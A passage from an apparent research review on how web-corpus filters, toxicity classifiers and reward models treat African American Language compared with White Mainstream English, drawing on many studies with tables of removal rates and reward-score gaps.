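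Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters help mostly by removing bad text at scale, because text that resembles the crawl is more likely to be noise. This is the strongest argument for filtering, and it doesn't depend on Wikipedia's style being superior. However, their experiments can't fully rule out that some of the gain comes from selecting text that resembles the test, because the top-scoring part of the reference set was also closer in content to the science questions.

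If the classifier's score measured general quality, training on high-scoring text should also help a model predict low-scoring text. Nait Saada and colleagues first tested this on text they had damaged by shuffling the words in a share of the documents. Models trained on less damaged text usually did better, even when tested on more damaged text. The pattern did not hold when the researchers divided crawled pages into bands by classifier score. Models trained on pages with average scores predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those bands did, possibly because the middle bands are more varied. The researchers also found that no reference set was best for every benchmark.

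Filtering also helped on average in other experiments, with exceptions. In *Organize the Web* (2025), Wettig, Lo and colleagues trained models of 1 billion parameters on text that had already passed simple rules. Selecting pages with the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 51.6% to 54.2%, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell from 57.5% to 56.0%. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reported significant gains on eight tasks from another filter based on a language model's ratings, compared with a random sample of the same web text.

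The benefit can also depend on model size. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models trained on FineWeb-Edu with models trained on RefinedWeb, a corpus cleaned mainly with rules. On tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, FineWeb-Edu improved accuracy by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion. Science results improved at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points respectively.

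In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Gao trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text, filtered to different degrees with a classifier like the one used for GPT-3. According to Gururangan and colleagues, aggressive filtering made the models worse at downstream tasks.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) goes further and argues that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all. The study compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the full sample if they trained on it for long enough. The test did not obviously favour unfiltered training, because the test text came partly from C4 and FineWeb-Edu, which are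 themselves filtered.

Mohri and colleagues project that, for the whole of Common Crawl, unfiltered text would overtake a rule-filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. This projection extends far beyond their experiments, and they accept that filtering still matters while computing power is limited. Any harm filtering does to rare text therefore comes with a real improvement today, but that improvement may shrink as training runs grow.

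### Style and substance

When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia, 5 to 7% of them crossed the usual cut-off. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb at this cut-off, or 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is a share of pages and the other a share of tokens, but they suggest that rewriting could increase the accepted text by more than half.

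The three classifiers in that test imitate a language model's ratings, without Wikipedia as a reference set, so their preference for encyclopaedic style must have come from those ratings or from how they learned them. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages with the same instructions, three students to a page. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The gap may be smaller for ordinary pages, because these were the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

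The scores reflect more than style. Wettig and colleagues sorted pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and comment sections. They measured the mix of topics and formats that each classifier selected, then drew random pages in the same proportions. The table compares the resulting models' average accuracy on the nine tasks. The reference set for the table's DCLM classifier is mostly conversations with GPT-4.

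| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 51.6% |
| Pages chosen by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 54.2% |
| Random pages with FineWeb-Edu's mixture | 53.8% |
| Pages chosen by the DCLM classifier | 55.1% |
| Random pages with DCLM's mixture | 52.8% |

The mixture of topics and formats alone accounts for 84% of FineWeb-Edu's gain but only 35% of DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu therefore improves results on these tasks mostly by selecting certain kinds of page, and ranking pages of the same kind adds little. Dropping that ranking would remove any penalty for informal writing within a topic and format, and would lower performance by 0.4 points. The mixture could still contain few pages in some formats, such as comment sections.

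Choosing pages by topic can let a few subjects fill much of a dataset. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that the three largest subject categories make up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu, leaving less room for law, business and entertainment. Some developers now avoid comparing unlike pages by scoring different kinds of text separately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that separates mathematics, code and science from other web text early on, with separate quality classifiers trained for English web text, science and code.

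Separate classifiers do not ensure factual accuracy. Mohri and colleagues expect large models to cope with junk, but not with false statements that appear often enough in otherwise good-looking text, such as many pages giving Copenhagen as the capital of France. A classifier that scores topic and style would accept those pages and might reject a correct page written in an unfamiliar style.

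## African American Language in open training corpora

An early figure on how filters treat African American Language (AAL) concerns a blocklist. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared two versions of C4, one with its blocklist and one without. The blocklist cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%. The losses were very uneven across the four varieties of English that an automatic detector can assign:

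| Variety assigned by the detector | Documents lost to the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

This is strong evidence of unequal treatment, but it isn't evidence that the filter removes text for being atypical. The list was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex", "porn" and a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves. The filter deletes any page that contains a listed word, so it keeps a page written entirely in AAL grammar if none appear and removes a highly predictable medical page if one does. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents by subject, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, health, law and politics.

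C4's strict English detector may also have removed some AAL for being atypical. Both versions had already passed this detector, so the 42% excludes any AAL it rejected.

### Recognising AAL automatically

These figures depend on a 2016 model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, which were matched to census data. The model learned which words were more common where more Black, Hispanic or white people lived. For each document it estimates a probability for each variety, and researchers usually assign the most probable one without asking the writers what they speak.

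In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same model to look for AAL in 12 open corpora, but they also checked its labels. Three native AAL speakers with linguistics training read 1,054 C4 texts that the model had labelled AAL and judged whether each contained any recognisable feature of the dialect.

| Model's probability of AAL | Documents in C4 | Share confirmed by speakers |
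|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

In every probability band, the speakers confirmed fewer than half of the model's labels, and they confirmed the smallest share in the highest band. The model relies on individual tokens, so a page that repeats a few tokens associated with AAL gets a high probability even if it contains no sentences. A list of rappers' names scored 0.80, as did a block of hash and equals signs from a computer program. Some texts were in other varieties that share features with AAL, such as Hawaiian Creole.

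Deas and colleagues count 280,604 documents in C4 as AAL, but the bands in the table hold about 60,000. Because the model assigns probabilities to four varieties, AAL can be the most probable at less than 0.5, and most of the counted documents must have scored below that level. The speakers did not check those documents. They also did not read pages that the model had assigned to another variety, so nobody knows how much AAL it missed. The true amount in C4 could be well below the count or above it.

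Much of the confirmed text was also a poor record of how people talk. The speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these seemed to have no human author, and others came from companies imitating the dialect, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below." Song lyrics were also common, and about 12% of the documents labelled AAL in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with a collection of hip hop lyrics. Runs that short can match by chance, but the search also missed lyrics with altered spelling.

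The blocklist achieved part of its purpose. In C4, the speakers judged 28.9% of the AAL texts inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% stereotypical or harmful. Without the blocklist, both figures were above 40%. These are personal judgements, and the three speakers agreed little more often than chance would predict. The blocklist also changed which grammatical features were common in the AAL texts. Sentences that omit "is" or "are", such as "he running", were the most common AAL feature without the blocklist and far less common with it.

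### AAL's share of 12 corpora

The table gives the share of documents that the detector labelled AAL. Deas and colleagues estimated this share from 250-gigabyte samples for the four largest corpora, which are marked with an asterisk.

| Corpus | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| OpenWebText | 0.01% |
| DCLM-Baseline* | 0.01% |
| Olmo-mix* | 0.02% |
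| Dolmino-mix | 0.03% |
| FineWeb* | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2* | 0.18% |

The highest and lowest shares in the table fit the idea that filtering removes AAL. RedPajama-v2, which has the highest, is a lightly filtered pool of web text, published with quality scores so that other developers can filter it themselves. The share in the heavily filtered FineWeb-Edu is 200 times lower. However, the estimate for RedPajama-v2 is uncertain by 0.09 percentage points either way, so its share may be no higher than Dolma's.

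FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu make a better comparison, because a quality classifier selected the second from the first. AAL's share falls by a factor of about 30, which is too large to be sampling error. This is close to a before-and-after measurement of the classifier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dialect. The detector labels many pages of lyrics and lists of rappers as AAL, and such pages would fail a test of educational value in any variety of English.

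About 17% of the documents labelled AAL appear in more than one of the 12 corpora, so a developer who combines corpora gets fewer distinct AAL documents than the sum of their counts.

### Sixteen filters on the same text

Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters directly on two sets of 235,490 documents from RedPajama-v2. The detector gave documents in the first set a probability of at least 0.8 of being AAL, and those in the second the same minimum probability of being white-aligned. The second set represents White Mainstream English (WME). To make the results comparable, the researchers standardised each filter's scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. They also reversed the sign of perplexity so that a higher score always meant a better chance of being kept.

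Thirteen of the 16 filters gave AAL the lower average. The paper's appendix describes what each filter measures, which makes it possible to group them:

| Type of filter | Number | AAL's average score compared with WME's |
|---|---|---|
| English detector | 1 | Lower |
| Toxicity classifier | 2 | Lower |
| Perplexity under a Wikipedia model | 1 | Probably lower |
| Quality classifier with a reference set | 8 | Higher for two trained on Wikipedia, lower for at least five |
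| Language model's ratings, or a classifier that imitates them | 4 | Lower for at least three |

Only one of the 16 filters measures perplexity. Like CCNet, it uses an n-gram model trained on Wikipedia. Deas and colleagues name two of the three exceptions and note that both use Wikipedia as a reference set. They would presumably have mentioned the perplexity filter too if it had been the third, so it was probably among the 13.

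The results from the two Wikipedia classifiers are hard to reconcile with the idea that a preference for encyclopaedic text must work against AAL. One possible explanation is the ratio that Nait Saada and colleagues derived, which can favour a page that a perplexity filter marks down. Another is that many of the pages labelled AAL are about musicians, and Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia classifier favoured musicians' websites. The classifiers may have been responding to discographies rather than dialect.

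It is also unclear how much the other 13 results reflect dialect. In C4, the speakers confirmed AAL in only about 30% of documents with an AAL probability of at least 0.8, the threshold used here. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the documents labelled AAL in this test contained none. The documents labelled AAL were also about a third shorter on average, and at least some quality classifiers give short pages lower scores. Scoring the same texts in both dialects would avoid these problems, and researchers have done this with reward models.

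Nine of the 16 differences were statistically significant. With so many documents, even a trivial difference should be significant, so the remaining filters probably treated the two sets almost alike on average, unless the researchers ran them on fewer texts.

The share of pages a filter removes depends on its cutoff as well as on average scores, and the same gap in averages puts AAL at a greater disadvantage when the filter is strict. Suppose that AAL scores 0.3 standard deviations below WME on average, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. A cutoff that removes the lowest-scoring 10% of WME pages would remove 16% of AAL pages. A stricter cutoff that keeps only the highest-scoring 10% of WME pages would keep 5.7% of AAL pages, little more than half the rate for WME.

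A classifier's average scores don't reliably show how much AAL a corpus loses. RedPajama's developers used one of the two Wikipedia classifiers that scored AAL higher, yet the corpus has the second-lowest share of AAL in the table. Other steps in its construction, or the choice of cutoff, must have mattered more than the classifier's average scores.

### Sources or filters

Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect AAL's representation more than filtering does. They base this on a second test, which compared how filters scored AAL in tweets, hip hop lyrics and transcripts of conversations with AAL speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. So the filters tended to favour the most natural AAL, but a web crawl contains few such transcripts.

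The test had no WME transcripts, so it can't show whether speakers of the two dialects would get equal scores for similar conversations. The texts also differed in average length, from 20 units for tweets to 60 for transcripts and 441 for lyrics, which could affect some of the scores. Still, the ranking suggests that spelling, vocabulary and genre matter a good deal, because the transcripts contain AAL without the distinctive words of lyrics and social media.

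The documents' sources support the same suggestion. Deas and colleagues could match only about 5% of the AAL documents in C4 to a list of 99,015 popular websites. Most of the matched documents came from entertainment sites, including lyrics pages, and many of the rest came from social media and forums. Removing every filter would not add the everyday speech that is missing from the crawl.

About 10% of Americans speak AAL by the estimate that Deas and colleagues cite, yet it makes up only 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered pool. Some gap is expected, since many web pages are not American and many AAL speakers write in WME. But so large a gap before any strict quality filter suggests that the sources contain little AAL. The share falls only by a further factor of 1.5 to 2.6 between that pool and C4 or RefinedWeb. For corpora like these, it is therefore plausible that the sources explain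 more of AAL's scarcity than the filters do.

It doesn't hold for FineWeb-Edu, whose classifier reduces AAL's share thirtyfold. A developer could start from sources rich in AAL and still lose nearly all of it to that classifier. The comparison also understates the effect of filtering in general, because RedPajama-v2's pages had already passed through the CCNet pipeline, whose language check may have removed some AAL.

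### Filters meant to reduce harm

Toxicity classifiers penalise AAL partly because of the labels they are trained on. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with these labels. Raters unfamiliar with AAL often mistake it for offensive language, and the comments collected for rating include many attacks on minorities, so the classifier learns to associate mentions of these groups with abuse. The first problem resembles typicality bias because raters penalise language they don't know, but the classifier doesn't measure how probable a text is.

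Xu and colleagues also measured the effect on a model, which the two counts of AAL in corpora did not cover. They used non-toxic tweets in AAL and versions in white-aligned English with roughly the same content. The perplexity of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, was already about three times as high on the AAL versions, a gap of 1.1 nats per token. They then tried several methods of making the model less toxic, including further training on only non-toxic comments. Perplexity rose on both dialects, but more on AAL. When they strengthened one method, which steers the model as it writes, perplexity on AAL reached almost 400 times that on white-aligned English.

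At its default strength, that method made perplexity nearly infinite, so the researchers used a hundredth of that strength for their main comparison. Part of the general rise in perplexity probably came from training on website comments and testing on tweets. The further training most closely resembles filtering a corpus for toxicity, though it adjusted a finished model instead of training a new one on filtered text.

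A newer benchmark, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured actual removal rates by the people a text mentions rather than by dialect. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl and linked the names in them to a database of 10.8 million people. They then grouped the people by gender and by whether their origin was Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial group includes African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that four of their seven filters removed.

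| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, partly because they target sexual content. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. Both quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often, and they removed far more text overall. But they were poor at catching harmful text. The Wikipedia classifier kept more than 90% of the sentences the other filters flagged.

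C4's word list removed a smaller share of pages about post-colonial people than of pages about Western people of the same gender. This is consistent with the 42% loss of documents in African American Language (AAL), because newspapers and encyclopaedias write about famous African Americans mostly in White Mainstream English. A corpus can therefore keep nearly all of those pages and still lose much of what people write in AAL.

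## Reward models scoring the same text in two dialects

Two studies have used reward models to score the same text in AAL and WME, so that the versions differ only in dialect. One found that every model favoured WME in its main test, while the other found small gaps, some favouring AAL and others WME. The studies also differed in which part of the text they put into each dialect and where they got their AAL.

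### Seventeen reward models and a translated benchmark

In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 open reward models with about 2 to 20 billion parameters. They used RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each question with a better and a worse answer. Removing items that contained code left 1,843 questions, mostly in White Mainstream English (WME). They translated all the questions and answers into African American Language (AAL) with two sets of rules. The first set changes grammar, so "What is identity theft?" becomes "What identity theft?" The second changes spelling to suggest pronunciation, so "the" can become "deh".

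A reward model gets an item right if it gives the better answer the higher score. Average accuracy fell from 78% in White Mainstream English (WME) to 74% in African American Language (AAL). All 17 models did worse in AAL, by 1 to 7 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The models were worse at telling good answers from bad ones in AAL. A fixed penalty for AAL would not have lowered accuracy, because both answers to each question were in the same dialect.

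Some of the errors concerned safety. One question asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in WME but below it in AAL.

Mire and colleagues also compared each model's scores for the same text in the two dialects. The table shows the average gap in standard deviations (the effect size), so that models with different reward scales can be compared. A positive number means that the WME version scored higher on average.

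| Texts compared | Models favouring WME | Models favouring AAL | No significant gap | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated pairs | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Two answers to a WME question | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 to 0.96 |
| Two answers to an AAL question | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Human-written pairs | 6 | 9 | 2 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

The dialect of the question made little difference. The average effect was 0.62 when the question was in WME and 0.57 when it was in AAL. Both figures are positive, so the models on average favoured WME answers whichever dialect the user wrote in. Training an assistant with these reward models would therefore push it towards WME even when the user writes in AAL.

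The last row of the table does not fit this pattern. It covers 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in AAL that people had rewritten in WME. More models favoured AAL than WME, and ten of the 17 effects were below 0.2 in size, which researchers conventionally regard as very small.

### Dialect or unnatural translation

The machine translations are often poor. One changed "euthanize" to "ufenize" and another changed "information" to "infermation". The answer to 45 divided by 9 became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." A reward model that gives such sentences lower scores may be penalizing errors that no AAL speaker would make.

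Mire and colleagues relied on earlier checks of the rules by AAL speakers. Three speakers had judged each grammar rule acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. But errors add up over a long answer. If each change independently had a 91.4% chance of being acceptable, an answer with ten changes would have only a 41% chance of containing no mistakes. For the spelling rules, AAL-speaking students had rated translated social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping their meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

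Translation errors may also explain some of the lost accuracy. The answer "1234" contains no words to translate, so the rules garbled only the refusal. In the division example, the wrong answer was "22.5", and one reward model preferred it to the garbled correct answer. Mire and colleagues assumed that the better answer stayed better after translation, which is doubtful when the rules damage a long good answer and leave a short bad one intact.

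The 2016 dialect detector gives weak further evidence that the translations were unnatural. It is unreliable and was trained on tweets. On average, it gave the better answers a 6% probability of being AAL before translation and 10% afterwards. It gave the human-written AAL texts 39% and their WME versions 19%. The translated answers therefore scored lower for AAL than tweets that people had deliberately rewritten in WME.

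The scores for the human-written pairs may also be unreliable, because the pairs are tweets with no questions. Mire and colleagues gave the reward models an empty question and treated each tweet as the answer. Reward models learn from assistants' replies, and nobody knows how reliably they score tweets presented this way, so Mire and colleagues gave the translated pairs more weight.

They also found that nine of the 17 models gave lower scores to human-written texts that the detector rated as more AAL-like. This correlation is across different texts, so differences in topic could explain it.

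*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites two studies which found that synthetic AAL understates the effects of dialect. In the reward model tests, however, the synthetic text produced the larger penalty, possibly because of the added misspellings. Mire and colleagues did not test this directly by comparing the translations with WME answers that contained just as many misspellings but no features of AAL. Their results are strong evidence that reward models penalise this kind of translated text, but they don't establish a general penalty for AAL as people write it.

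### Ten reward models and reworded questions

In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), Yang changed only the dialect of the question. The questions came from ReDial, a set of about 1,200 problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning that AAL speakers had rewritten in their dialect. Ten reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, scored the same correct answer after both versions of each question. Yang subtracted the AAL score from the WME score, so a positive gap favours WME.

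Eight of the ten models had a statistically significant gap. Five favoured WME and three favoured AAL. The direction also changed with the type of problem:

| Type of problem | Average gap in score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

None of these effects was larger than 0.25 standard deviations. The averages combine models whose scores vary by very different amounts, so the models with the widest range of scores affect the averages most.

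This result does not contradict the preference for WME answers that Mire and colleagues found, because Yang never tested an answer in AAL. It also matters less for training. Suppose a good answer scores 2.0 and a bad one 1.0 when the question is in WME, and that switching the question to AAL lowers both scores by 0.5. The difference is still 1.0, so the predicted chance that a rater would choose the good answer is 73% in both dialects. A constant added to every answer's reward also cancels out in the formula for preference training with a KL penalty, when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The dialect of a question therefore affects this kind of training only if it changes the differences between answers. Yang scored only the correct answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it does.

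Yang then tested individual words and word fragments (tokens) on their own, outside the texts. The reward models scored each token as an answer to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some tokens, such as "wanna" and "lil", occurred only in the AAL texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", only in the WME texts. Nine of the ten models gave AAL tokens a higher average score than WME tokens, and the tenth had a tiny gap in the other direction. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations.

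This counts against the idea that reward models penalise AAL vocabulary wherever it appears. But the test is odd, because few of the tokens are sensible answers. The two groups also differ in meaning and formality, so dialect may not explain the gap.

### Other costs of AAL for language models

Yang also measured the loss of nine base language models on the same questions, without a reward model. Their loss was on average 0.56 nats per token higher on the AAL questions than on the WME versions, and the gap was between 0.47 and 0.66 nats for every model. The earlier example of a perplexity cutoff used the average.

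The gap depends on the kind of text. For tweets, typical perplexity was 2.89 times as high in AAL as in WME, a difference of about 1.06 nats per token. Xu and colleagues found a similar, threefold difference with the much older GPT-2. AAL's scarcity in training corpora is a plausible cause, but Yang did not train any models to test this.

To see how dialect might affect learning, Yang compared gradients. The gradient of a text describes how training on that text would change each of the model's parameters. The similarity between two gradients is 1 if both texts would change the model in the same way, and about 0 if the changes would be unrelated. Yang compared each WME question with its AAL version and with several deliberately damaged versions. The table also gives each version's perplexity relative to the original.

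| Compared with the original WME question | Relative perplexity | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same question in AAL | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| 15% of characters deleted | 2.06 | 0.36 |
| 5% random characters inserted | 1.58 | 0.47 |
| 5% of characters replaced | 1.36 | 0.50 |
| Random capital letters | 1.41 | 0.34 |
| A different WME question | not applicable | 0.57 |

The gradient for a WME question was less similar to the gradient for its AAL version than to the gradient for an unrelated WME question. A model might therefore transfer less of what it learns from WME to the same material in AAL. However, shared wording and format may have made the gradients for unrelated questions more similar, and a gradient at a single point does not show what a model would learn over a full training run.

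AAL also lowered the models' accuracy on ReDial by 3.09 percentage points, while the damaged versions and translations into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. In a further test, all eight models scored lower in AAL. With step-by-step reasoning, even OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the strongest, fell from 91.1% to 88.0%.

One possible cause of the accuracy gap is that tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, produce slightly more tokens for AAL. Yang tested this by making nine models read text one character at a time. The gap widened for five models and narrowed for four, so tokenization does not seem to be the main cause.

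### Why improbable text does not always score low

On the ReDial questions, three of the eight significant gaps in reward favoured AAL, as did the averages for logic and planning, even though the language models gave the AAL version a higher perplexity in 96% of pairs. If typicality bias simply meant that reward models give lower scores to less probable text, nearly every reward model should have favoured WME on every type of problem.

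Four of the ten reward models started from versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two favoured WME, with gaps of 0.41 and 0.01, and two favoured AAL, with gaps of 0.19 and 0.22. Reward models can inherit value biases from the language models they start from, but the shared origin of these four did not determine which dialect they favoured. The steps after pretraining must have affected that preference.

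The human-written pairs are better evidence about answers. Most come from the collection of tweets in which Yang found AAL's perplexity to be 2.89 times as high. Language models gave the AAL version a higher perplexity in 92% of those pairs, yet nine of the 17 reward models in the study by Mire and colleagues preferred AAL. The two studies used different models, but the perplexity gap is so large and consistent that the language models underlying most of those reward models would probably show it too.

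How a reward model computes its score may also matter. Five of the 17 models were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a language model to fit preference data without a separate reward model. The reward they imply for an answer *y* to a question *x* depends on the ratio of two probabilities:

$$r(x,y) \propto \log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

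If an AAL answer is equally improbable before and after DPO training, its improbability cancels out, as it can in a quality classifier. Four of the five DPO models favoured AAL in the human-written pairs, and three of those four had the strongest preference for it among all 17 reward models. Of the other 12, five favoured AAL, five favoured the other dialect and two showed no significant gap.

All five DPO models still favoured WME in the machine-translated pairs, so this cancellation doesn't protect every unusual text. The results also don't rule out a smaller role for typicality. A reward model could mark improbable text down slightly while responding more strongly to tone, subject or length. Neither study compared reward with log-likelihood text by text while holding quality constant, which researchers would need to do to measure that role.

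Neither study trained an assistant against these reward models either, so the size of the effect on a finished assistant is unknown.

### Whether a model should answer in the user's dialect

Many AAL speakers also prefer WME answers, so a reward model's preference for them is not necessarily a fault. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) asked 498 AAL speakers to answer difficult questions about short videos. Participants could accept a suggestion from a simulated AI assistant or work out the answer themselves. One assistant wrote in WME and the other in AAL.

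The roughly 400 participants who noticed the difference in dialect accepted the WME assistant's suggestions slightly more often (an effect of 0.12 standard deviations), trusted it more (0.19) and found it less frustrating (0.21). They showed a clearer preference for it when they had to choose one assistant (0.44). Many called the WME assistant easier to understand or more formal. Some enjoyed the AAL assistant or felt it spoke as they did, while others thought it sounded fake or mocking.

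GPT-4 had translated the suggestions into AAL, and other participants had checked that they sounded like AAL. The experiment therefore tested how people react to a machine using their dialect in a factual task with no social purpose. The results might differ in casual conversation.

The dialect people want from a model seems to depend on context. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which dialect they would want in seven situations. They mostly preferred WME for formal uses such as email. They were more open to AAL for casual uses, but generally wanted to choose the dialect themselves. Automatic matching was more acceptable for text messages, where the model completes the user's own writing.

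The same researchers had 228 Black Americans judge AAL written by three language models. When the models had real examples to imitate, their text seemed about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech. Without examples, the models often refused or ignored the instructions. Quality was also uneven, and raters leaned slightly towards seeing Llama 3's continuations of tweets as mockery.

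Heavy respelling seems to be a particular problem. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), Finch, Paek and colleagues asked 12 AAL-speaking students to rate text chatbots that used different amounts of AAL. The WME chatbot scored best on every measure. The chatbots with the most AAL scored worst, and they relied heavily on spellings meant to suggest pronunciation, much like the second set of translation rules in the reward model study. A reward model that gives such answers lower scores may match the preferences of the people whose dialect the answers imitate.

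Results differed for spoken chatbots. Eight students rated them, and the most successful one had an African American voice but used WME wording. The samples were small and all the raters attended one university, but the results suggest that people may want a familiar voice without wanting a chatbot to write in AAL.

None of this justifies a model understanding AAL less well than WME. Someone who writes in AAL and wants an answer in WME still needs that answer to be correct. The 3.09-point loss on ReDial and a reward model's failure to recognise a proper refusal are both failures of understanding, which developers can try to fix without making the model write in AAL.

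Whether a model writes in the dialect matters more when it is continuing someone's own writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports a test of six models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, on 17,479 AAL tweets. After an opening in AAL, all six tended to favour a WME continuation over an AAL one. The bias was strongest for double negatives and similar grammatical features. However, a language model wrote the WME versions, so part of the preference may have been for machine-written text.

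The researchers reduced this bias without retraining the models, by adjusting their internal activity as they ran, and largely preserved their fluency in WME. This suggests a developer could offer a choice of dialect and keep WME as the default. A reward model would then need to reward good AAL answers when users ask for them. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Yang tested questions that explicitly request AAL, so it is unknown whether reward models already do this.

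## Human raters' preference for familiar text

Reward models did not consistently give dialect lower scores for being improbable. But they learn from people's judgements, which may favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that they do, and that this preference is a major cause of mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's answers to a few likely ones. In their example, a user asks a model five times for a joke about coffee and each time gets the same one, in which the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged.

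Cognitive psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. A rater with these habits would pick the more familiar of two equally good answers.

### Typicality bias as a formula

Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as a sum:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

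The first term is the answer's true merit. The second is a weight α times the answer's log-likelihood under a base model, which stands in for familiarity. The third is noise that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If α is zero, raters have no typicality bias.

Suppose two answers have equal merit, but one has a log-likelihood of −1.0 and the other −2.0. If α is 0.5, the first gets a reward 0.5 higher, and the standard preference formula predicts that raters will choose it 62% of the time.

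### Estimating the bias from helpfulness ratings

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs of answers with equal merit, which they took from *HelpSteer*, a dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built at the chip company NVIDIA. A single model with 43 billion parameters wrote four answers to each prompt. About 200 contractors in the United States then rated the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated each answer on its own instead of choosing between two. The final dataset has 37,120 rated answers.

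Zhang and colleagues found 6,874 pairs in which two answers to the same prompt had the same correctness rating. They tested whether the answer with the higher average log-likelihood per token also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated effect of log-likelihood on helpfulness, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.07, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

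An α of 0.57 means that an answer one nat per token more likely than its rival has a 64% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating. Most gaps were smaller. At a gap of one standard deviation, about 0.6 nats, the chance is 59%.

The result held in a larger analysis of 28,283 pairs, which included answers with different correctness ratings and adjusted for the difference. In that analysis, α was 0.46 with Llama and 0.49 with GLM. Both analyses predict which answer got the higher helpfulness rating, so they exclude pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Such ties were probably common, since HelpSteer's answers could form around 50,000 pairs. The bias across all pairs would be weaker than these estimates suggest.

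An appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* examines four other preference datasets. Two rely on human judgements, one on GPT-4's, and one on a mixture. On 2,500 pairs from each dataset, five base models each gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of cases. The lowest figure is within sampling error of 50%, but most are clearly above it. The researchers did not match the answers on correctness, so the preferred answers may be more probable because they are better. This makes the results much weaker evidence of bias than the HelpSteer test.

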